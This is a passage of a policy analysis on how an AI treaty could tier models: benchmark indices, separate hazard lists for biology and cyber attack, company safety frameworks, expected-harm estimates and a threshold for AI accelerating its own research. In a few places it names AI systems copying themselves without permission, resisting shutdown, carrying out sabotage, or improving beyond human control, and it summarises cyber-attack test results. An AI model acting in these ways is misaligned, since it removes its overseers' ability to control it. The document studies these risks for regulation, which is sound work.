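By late 2026 these three benchmarks are effectively saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's latest model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are far harder than any in MATH-level-5. The case is slightly less clear for GPQA-diamond, on which Enterprise DNA, a directory that takes the figure from Epoch AI, lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.9%. Some of the missing points may be due to faulty questions or to safeguards that keep the model from answering some biology and chemistry questions.

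The formula's maximum score is 4.90, for a model that gets everything right, so today's leading models would cluster near the top. This would matter little for a threshold at GPT-4o's level, but it would make the formula useless for a tier meant to include only the strongest models.

Replacing the tests every six months creates another problem, because a score of 2 on the old set may not mean the same as a score of 2 on the new one. A treaty that lasts for decades needs a way to compare scores across test sets.

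### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) connects old and new benchmarks through the models that have taken both. Suppose that models from 2023 took only an easy test, models from 2026 took only a hard one, and a few models from 2025 took both. If those few score around 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one, the gap shows how much harder the hard test is, which lets you place the 2023 and 2026 models on the same scale.

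*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method and also uses it to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method makes no assumptions about how capability depends on a model's release date or training compute, which helps if a treaty uses the index as a check on compute. Google DeepMind paid for the work and some of its researchers took part, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

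The calculation gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise from there as capability increases. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of about 145. A model with a capability of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML but 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores.

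The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. Saturated benchmarks stay in the calculation because they still help to place older models. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so somebody has to keep writing harder tests for the best models.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Each score comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. Epoch AI also estimates a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

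In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Fable 5.1 at 164. If it is still near there, a lead of about five points is enough to be nearly certain which model is ahead, and the gap has a standard deviation of roughly two points. If a treaty had set its threshold at Opus 5.5, Astra would probably be above it, but a government could fairly object that there was a 28% chance it wasn't. The treaty would have to specify how sure inspectors need to be that a model is above the threshold.

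There is decent evidence that the index measures something real. Ho and colleagues found that their statistical model explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and found a 0.95 correlation across 118 model versions. But both samples cover several years of progress, so the earlier caution about comparing old models with new ones applies here too.

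The score is also not fully settled. Lee's article gave Astra 166, three points below its present score. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, which moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and it says that a model's score may shift slightly whenever new data arrive for other models. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the new method cannot handle a perfect score, so Epoch AI counts 100% as 99.9%, and the choice of cut-off affects the results. This matters most at the top of the scale, where a treaty would put its strictest tier, because leading models now get perfect or nearly perfect scores on several hard tests.

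None of this is a big problem for a research group that wants to follow trends. It is more awkward for a treaty, because a country's model could change tier after somebody else released one. States could avoid this by freezing a version of the index for a year or two at a time.

### Whether a general score says anything about danger

One objection is that a treaty is meant to cover dangerous models, and a model that is good at maths and general knowledge need not be dangerous. Even among ordinary skills, the order of the leading models depends on the subject. Lee reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, by 167 to 164. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the group built a separate cyber index with 34 additional ones.

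Defenders of a general scale can reply that the score only has to serve as a first screen. Models that score high enough would go on to expensive tests for biology, hacking and other hazards, and the results would determine which duties apply. If a harmless model scored high enough, its developer would only have to do some extra testing. Since abilities tend to rise together, a general-purpose model that does badly on every ordinary test is unlikely to have expert skill in making pathogens.

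A general capability scale works well for the film studio in the earlier example, whose video model used a lot of compute but would do badly on all four JRC tests. The security start-up is a harder case. If its hacking model got 99% on HumanEval, 60% on MATH-level-5, 60% on MMLU-Pro and 35% on GPQA-diamond, its combined score would be about 0.80, below GPT-4o's. The three-step screening would have stopped it at MMLU-Pro anyway. Epoch AI likewise warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A general scale would need a separate rule for such models, such as a duty to test any model that a developer has trained specifically for hacking or biology.

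The gate would also have to be fairly low. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI's researchers recently had GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. A gate that let through only the very best models would probably have missed GLM 5.3. The JRC proposal would raise the gate every six months, which would make such misses more likely over time.

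But a fixed low gate will soon screen out very few models. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and scores about 139 in Epoch AI's data. That is well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored above GPT-4o in the JRC table. With a gate at GPT-4o's level, most new general-purpose models would go on to the hazard tests, and the general score would mainly exempt small and narrow models from them.

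## The case for a separate list for each hazard

If most new models pass the general gate, the hazard tests will mostly determine each model's tier. A treaty could skip the general score and list models by hazard. It would have separate tiers for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, automated AI research, and loss of control, which means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. A model could be in Tier 2 for cyber attack and in no strict tier for anything else, and its developer would have only the duties that apply to cyber attack.

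Governments seem readier to negotiate about particular harms than about AI in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart the two presidents were on general rules in November. Yet that month they addressed one specific danger by agreeing that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement is also weak evidence that states would accept a list of models, because it covers how armed forces use AI and needs no such list.

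Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks calls for such an agreement are unrealistic at present. Negotiators would first need a shared perception of the threat, like the fear of nuclear war that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. If Lewis is right, a biology list probably has better prospects than a general scale, because governments are more likely to fear a pandemic, which could hurt every country, than a high maths score.

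Safeguards also differ from one harm to another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected companies early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Early access would not protect people from a model that helps design pathogens, because human immune systems can't be patched like software. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses known to infect humans. Inspectors could not tell from a general score which of these measures to require.

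### How closely dangerous abilities follow general ability

Separate lists are worth the trouble only if they would sort models differently from a general score. For chatbots, the difference looked small in 2024. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models a general score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, using principal component analysis as the JRC proposal does. They then compared it with the models' scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests hazardous knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for computer security. (They print these as negative numbers because they count more hazardous knowledge as less safety.)

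Hazardous knowledge followed general ability about as closely as ordinary skills do. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its general index, though some of that correlation is automatic because the index includes those benchmarks.

The 2024 figures probably overstate how well a general score would work in a treaty. The models ranged from half a billion weights to more than a hundred billion, which inflates the correlation just as a wide range of release dates does. WMDP's questions are also multiple-choice, so they test knowledge rather than practical skill. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model's theoretical knowledge of computer security had improved but that it posed no greater risk in practical hacking challenges.

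Hacking ability can also jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It was much less clear that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. In curl, which is heavily audited, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. "Cyber attack" may therefore be too broad for a single list. The jump does not prove that hacking ability advanced faster than general ability, though, because Epoch AI compared the model with a cyber trend and not with the model's general score.

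In biology, written tests hardly separate the leading general models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on a test of laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens, against 31% for human experts. The top five models were within one percentage point of each other. A treaty threshold set at the experts' score would cover all 13 models, which would probably be too strict, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than successfully guiding someone through it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

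General ability is a particularly poor guide to loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how safely models behaved as agents and their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. States would have to decide whether a loss-of-control tier covers what a model can do, such as copy itself to other computers, or what it tends to do, such as copy itself without permission.

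Automated AI research is probably at the other extreme. It relies heavily on coding, maths and long technical projects, all of which general benchmarks already cover.

### Biological design tools

A general scale does not work for biological design tools, which are models trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. A researcher might enter a protein and ask what a mutation would do to it, or ask for a new sequence with some useful property. Most such tools cannot answer a maths question or write a program, so their general scores would be meaningless. Hobbhahn and colleagues, who designed the JRC score, warn that coding benchmarks would not be effective for assessing abilities in biology.

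A compute threshold might miss these tools too. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that compute strongly predicts what chatbots can do, but that nobody knows how far this holds for biological tools.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A treaty would not need to restrict most of them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment that rated 13 of 57 state-of-the-art tools "Red", meaning high concern.

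Design tools also need a different kind of tier. GovAI points out that some could make deadlier attacks possible without making attacks any easier for amateurs. Tier 2 of the illustrative schedule concerns people with ordinary technical training, so it would miss a tool that only a skilled virologist could use, however dangerous the result. A biology list would need a second description for models that let experts make something more dangerous than they otherwise could.

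Even a single score for biology could mislead. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, reports that overall rankings hide large differences between types of task, one of which is classifying viruses.

People who favour one scale can reply that a design tool needs a skilled user, and that general models are starting to take that user's place. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites evaluations in which AI agents chose and ran several biological tools. In *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), the average biosecurity risk score of the models tested rose from 0.359 to 0.475 when they could use tools over several rounds. If amateurs need a strong general model to get something dangerous out of a design tool, controlling the general models would remove much of the risk.

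This reply is reasonable for amateurs, but a trained virologist does not need an AI agent. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, models with lower initial scores also tended to gain more from tools, perhaps because they had more room to improve. A general model just below the treaty's threshold could therefore become considerably more dangerous once connected to a design tool.

### What separate lists would cost

Each hazard needs its own tests, and specialists to write and run them. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, considers cyber testing quite mature but tests for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. Some of this work might be redundant for general models, since Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component behind benchmark scores and a second that was only borderline significant. But Epoch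 AI's general index includes so few cyber benchmarks that this finding is little evidence of whether a separate cyber list would be redundant.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the best test of a dangerous ability may itself contain dangerous information. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model, uses public biology tests alongside private ones for dual-use and high-risk abilities. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. That makes it safer to share, but it measures relevant knowledge, not whether a model could help somebody carry out an attack. Rival governments would not want to give each other their best questions about pathogens or their unpublished software flaws.

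Even the results of an assessment can be sensitive. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index that rated 13 tools "Red" does not disclose which tools it assessed. A treaty that named the tools would help inspectors, but attackers could also use it to choose which ones to download.

States would also argue about where to draw each line. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Negotiators could do the same for every hazard. But separate lists would also give them more to trade. A state that is behind in hacking might accept strict limits on its biology models in return for strict limits on its rival's hacking models.

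Finally, the lists will omit some hazards because nobody foresaw them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that risk assessment in the nuclear and aerospace industries works because engineers can specify how a system might fail. Engineers cannot do this for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. Suppose a model turned out to be very good at manipulating financial markets. No hazard list would cover it until states added a new one, whereas a general score would at least show that the model was very capable. This is a good reason to keep a general score, although inspectors would still need other tests to learn what to guard against.

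### A general screen followed by hazard tests

Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the JRC's proposal for a general score, suggests using both kinds of test:

1. Every general-purpose model takes inexpensive general benchmarks, plus efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control.
2. A model takes the more expensive hazard tests if it scores above a threshold. Models intended for high-risk fields take them whatever their general score.

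Vanschoren wrote this for the EU AI Act, but a treaty could use the same arrangement and base each model's tier on its hazard test results. Two hypothetical models illustrate how this would compare with the alternatives.

The general model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval. Its combined score under the JRC formula is 2.28, well above GPT-4o's 0.99. The model helps ordinary technicians a lot with cyber attacks but little with biology. The other model is a protein-design tool that helps experienced biologists make more dangerous pathogens than they could alone. It cannot read the benchmark questions, so it scores zero on all four tests and gets the lowest possible combined score, −5.25.

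| Treaty design | General model | Protein-design tool |
|---|---|---|
| One general scale, with the line at GPT-4o | Above the line, with the same duties as a model that is dangerous in biology | Below the line, with no special duties |
| Separate hazard lists | Tier 2 for cyber attack only | Tier 2 for biology, if the tier covers help to experts |
| General screen, then hazard tests | Passes the screen, takes the hazard tests and enters Tier 2 for cyber attack | Fails the screen, but takes the biology tests because of its field and enters Tier 2 for biology |

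The combined design produces the same results as the separate lists and avoids testing weak general models for every hazard. But it classifies the protein tool correctly only because of the exception for high-risk fields. Vanschoren's examples of such fields are medical diagnostics and critical infrastructure, and a company that sells protein design to drug makers might say it belongs to neither. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would probably not apply to such a narrow tool.

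A treaty could close this gap by requiring a biology test for any model trained mainly on biological sequences. More than a thousand such tools exist, so it would need a quick first check, perhaps whether the training data included viruses that infect humans. That check would not be foolproof, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers have filtered out.

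### Red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a short list of things to forbid outright. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French Center for AI Safety, argued that governments have to agree on what to forbid even if their plans for AI differ (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

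According to the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, the call does not choose the red lines itself, but its suggestions include bans on lethal autonomous weapons, bioweapon design, mass surveillance, social scoring and AI systems that copy themselves. Some of these are uses of AI, so they could not go on a list of models. A government can, for example, run mass surveillance with a model that would not be in a strict tier for any hazard.

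The World Economic Forum (2025) gives examples of red lines that are closer to a hazard list: replicating without authorisation, breaking into computer systems, and enabling weapons of mass destruction. Testers can check whether a model can do these things. But a red line on behaviour covers only what a model does, so a model that can break into a power company's computers but reliably refuses to would not cross it. That model would still belong in a strict capability tier, because tiers cover what a model could do, and somebody who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

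An outright ban also gives less warning than a set of tiers. If states forbid only models that can do most of the work of making a pathogen, they place no duties on the developer of a model that can do nearly that much. With a lower tier, inspectors would already be watching the developer as its models approached the banned level.

Campaigners also disagree about which dangers belong on the list. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, lists scams and the manipulation of children as well as models that resist shutdown. Participants at a Geneva event covered by the Global Network Initiative wanted to derive the red lines from human rights law. A treaty on weapons could leave most of these harms to national law, but some governments may not join if it omits the harms they care about most.

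Agreement can be slow even on a single hazard. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes a two-tier approach in the UN talks on autonomous weapons that would ban some systems and restrict the rest. States still disagree about what belongs in each tier. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, so the campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without a treaty.

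## Turning developers' capability levels into a common international scale

The leading AI companies already sort their own models by hazard. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, they promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and twelve companies have now published safety frameworks. Most of these frameworks contain capability levels. Each level describes a dangerous thing a model might be able to do, and any model that matches it should get stronger safeguards. States could agree on common wording and tests for these levels and turn them into treaty tiers.

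Some of the companies want common rules too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised frameworks and for public institutions that can test models before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) urges countries to align their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

### The levels at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its list of versions on 2 December. For the other two companies in the table, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. Either company may have changed its wording since.

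| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | High: gives novices meaningful help to create them | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause severe additional harm |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Stands in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | No level |
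| Cyber attack | No level | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened systems without human help | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress speeds up substantially from its historical pace |

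The companies agree most closely about known biological weapons, where all three levels resemble Tier 2 of the illustrative schedule. But they measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's level for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. The same model provides more uplift against an older baseline, so states would have to agree on a baseline date.

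Anthropic also has a level for loss of control. An AI system reaches this level if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model could reach this level without new abilities if a company or government gave it more responsibility. A treaty that listed only models and their abilities would miss that change.

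Any worldwide scale would also have to work for China. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer. China has an official framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). National Technical Committee 260, which sets cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator.

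The Chinese framework separates risks inherent in AI from risks in its applications and from secondary effects, and an appendix gives principles for grading them. Grading risks is different from grading models, since one model can carry several risks. But the framework also warns in its preface about automated cyber attacks and about AI that speeds up its own improvement, perhaps beyond human control, so negotiators would share at least two worries even without a common set of levels.

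### Expected harm as a common unit

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who also campaigned for the red lines, suggested the project that became *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Anterola and colleagues look for a minimum level that every company could accept, together with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter levels for themselves. For biological and cyber attacks, they translate the different wordings into expected harm:

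expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues assume, for example, that without AI there would be 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks on large companies a year, with half succeeding and costing $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They assume that if anyone could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, there would be 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% would succeed. The model would then add 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

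They repeat the calculation for nine other types of attack and get $67.9 billion in added harm, compared with about $500 billion in cybercrime damage without AI. The total changes with who can use the model:

| Access to the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
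| Only vetted users | $0.32 billion |
| Only the company's staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

They use $1 billion as a reference point, the amount of damage at which California law treats a risk as catastrophic. To get below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). A treaty could use a figure like this to set duties for different kinds of release, which would help with cases like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

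Anterola and colleagues make clear that their numbers are uncertain. They chose most of the inputs, including the effects of each access rule, as illustrations, and the $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's $1 billion also refers to a single incident, while their totals add up a year of mostly small crimes. The totals leave out any benefit from defenders using AI, but the paper shows that $18.25 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from phishing, common malware and other low-skill attacks.

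The total depends little on hacking skill, which is a more serious problem for a capability scale. Low-skill attacks account for nearly $50 billion of it, and that amount would still count for a model that always failed the full simulated attack from which the 60% figure comes. On these assumptions, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would both be far above $1 billion, although only Mythos Preview can complete the attack.

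The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that companies mostly use capability levels because they are easier to measure than risk and closer to the harm than training compute. It compares AI with aviation, where regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have good data on failures. Expected harm seems more useful for deciding how a developer may release a model than for deciding which tier the model belongs in.

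### A workable floor for cyber attack

Anterola and colleagues base their minimum cyber level on TLO rather than on the dollar figures. In this test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A model reaches the level if it sometimes completes the whole attack within 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, and Mythos Preview succeeded six times.

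The rule has to specify the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails every attempt might succeed with a larger budget.

Anterola and colleagues also want to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, so they require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a statistical range for the model's success rate, to be above zero. But this adds no protection, because the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

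A dangerous model can also avoid being listed by chance. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. With 60 attempts, the chance of failing them all falls to about 5%. A treaty would need to set a fairly large number of attempts and specify how many successes show that a model has the capability.

Anterola and colleagues suggest levels above this minimum for finding and exploiting flaws in real software and for breaking into hardened targets without help. States would probably need these higher levels soon, because most leading models may already have reached a level that two companies' models reached in April 2026.

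The two April releases show what a common level could change. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber attack, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on TLO, but Anthropic had no cyber level to apply to it. Anthropic had described such a level in an earlier version of its policy, where it said the exact threshold was unclear, and dropped the category in February 2026. It still gave early access only to selected companies, so the missing level does not show carelessness. But an outsider could not have predicted from the policy that Anthropic would restrict access.

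### Why biology has no usable floor

For biology, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, getting materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. They multiply together the probabilities of success at each stage because an attacker has to complete all six. Some stages can be easier than they look, since an attacker may have several ways to get materials or deliver the agent and needs only one to work.

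They want a test that leading models have not maxed out, that others have validated, and that covers the whole chain. TLO comes close to this for cyber attack, though nobody outside the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs it, had independently replicated the results. No biological test meets all three conditions:

| Test | Room left at the top? | Validated by others? | Covers the whole chain? |
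|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No, mainly enhancement |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No, only planning |
| Anthropic's trials with human participants | Does not apply | Only partly | Nearly |

Anthropic's trials are the most relevant, and the uplift measured in 2025 was close to the company's own warning level. But other laboratories cannot repeat these trials. Estimates are also hard to check because there is almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks, whereas breach reports and insurance claims should eventually show whether an estimate of ransomware damage was wrong.

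Anterola and colleagues can therefore only sketch a floor that might be set once experts have estimated the uplift at each stage. It might apply to a model that doubles an attacker's overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. They would count the doubling only if it came mainly from help with getting materials, preparing the agent or delivering it, since models already do about as well on planning as the tests can measure.

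This restriction seems inconsistent with their own formula. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of planning an attack properly and a 1% chance of getting through all the other stages. The overall chance is 0.4%. A model that raises either the first figure to 80% or the second to 2% doubles the overall chance to 0.8%, and so doubles the expected harm.

The help models can give with planning is limited, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%. If models have already reached that limit, new ones cannot add much. But the earlier gain still counts when measured against a 2021 baseline, so whether today's models are above the floor could depend on the choice of baseline date.

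### Five times faster than trend

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues start from the companies' own capability levels rather than an estimate of harm, because nobody has seen AI research run without people. Anthropic's level was reached when the pace of AI progress doubled. Over a year, that gives two years' worth of progress, or 12 extra months. OpenAI's level was five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If that means three months, it gives 15 months' worth of progress, which is also 12 extra months. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either level.

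The proposed common minimum is the fivefold version, which is met when AI progress is at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The proposal uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare each company's latest leading model with an earlier one. The trend has to be calculated from a fixed period. Otherwise a steady acceleration would keep raising it, and models might never break it.

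Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index when it was released on 7 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 152, but it had come out only 61 days earlier, so they instead use Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos Preview and scored 145. For the baseline, they use Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 357 days later and scored 138.

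recent pace = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year

baseline pace = (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year

ratio = 43.58 ÷ 16.36 = 2.66

The ratio is below 5, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 3.29, which is also too low. The scores were read off a chart and the baseline comes from just two models, but the conclusion looks fairly safe because the baseline pace would have to be about half as high for the ratio to reach 5.

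The rule itself is less convincing. A company that kept up a ratio of 2.66 for a year would gain about 20 extra months of progress, well over the 12 that make the two companies' levels equivalent, without ever reaching the fivefold line. The rule also lags behind current progress, because testers measure the latest model before it has had time to speed up research. A company could delay a release to lower its apparent pace. A jump in scores could also come from buying more chips, though Anterola and colleagues reasonably point out that unusually fast progress might justify extra precautions whatever its cause.

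Anthropic has already declared that its own AI research level has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November that bases this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the level, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the level covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

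A treaty that listed only models would have trouble with this, since no existing model had met the level. States would have to attach the duties to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive similarly proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely (Amodei, 2026).

### Why the levels are hard to combine

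Google DeepMind's cyber level depends on whether a model leads to additional harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but stay below Google DeepMind's, for instance if good safeguards kept criminals from using it. Inspectors can test what a model can do, but to establish how much harm it would add, they would need to agree on something like the expected-harm calculation, whose inputs are uncertain.

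Companies also run many of their tests in private. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on OpenAI's internal version of CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws. The best result in the published 2025 study of the full test was about 20%. Some of the difference must come from improvements in models since then, but outsiders cannot tell how much comes from OpenAI's choice of tasks and tools.

The frameworks give outsiders little other information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that copied its rivals' best practice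 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a common standard could improve on every framework by combining what they already contain.

A company's classification may also reflect caution instead of a test result. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its lower biological level in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's own level. These labels alone do not show that Gemini was less dangerous. If cautious labels led to international inspections, companies might stop applying them as a precaution.

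Finally, the levels keep changing. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. It added a level for AI research in 2024, split it in two in 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the AI research level in April and July. Anterola and colleagues published their comparison on 20 July using the April wording, which had been replaced 12 days earlier. The July version adds a requirement that AI progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI.

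Some of these changes were improvements. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted that its level for new biological weapons, read literally, already covered Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models, because they gave experts "significant help". In May it replaced this level with the current test, whether a model can stand in for a rare specialist. Anthropic (2026) had also conceded in February that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research level required more subjective judgement than it would like.

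Other changes weakened Anthropic's promises. The company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The present policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a fair argument for a treaty, but it also means that without one, states cannot count on voluntary levels to stay the same.

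### A proposed American hazard scale

A government could avoid these problems by writing the levels itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper from November, objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that the US standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

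The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies to check the safeguards, as federal examiners do at large banks.

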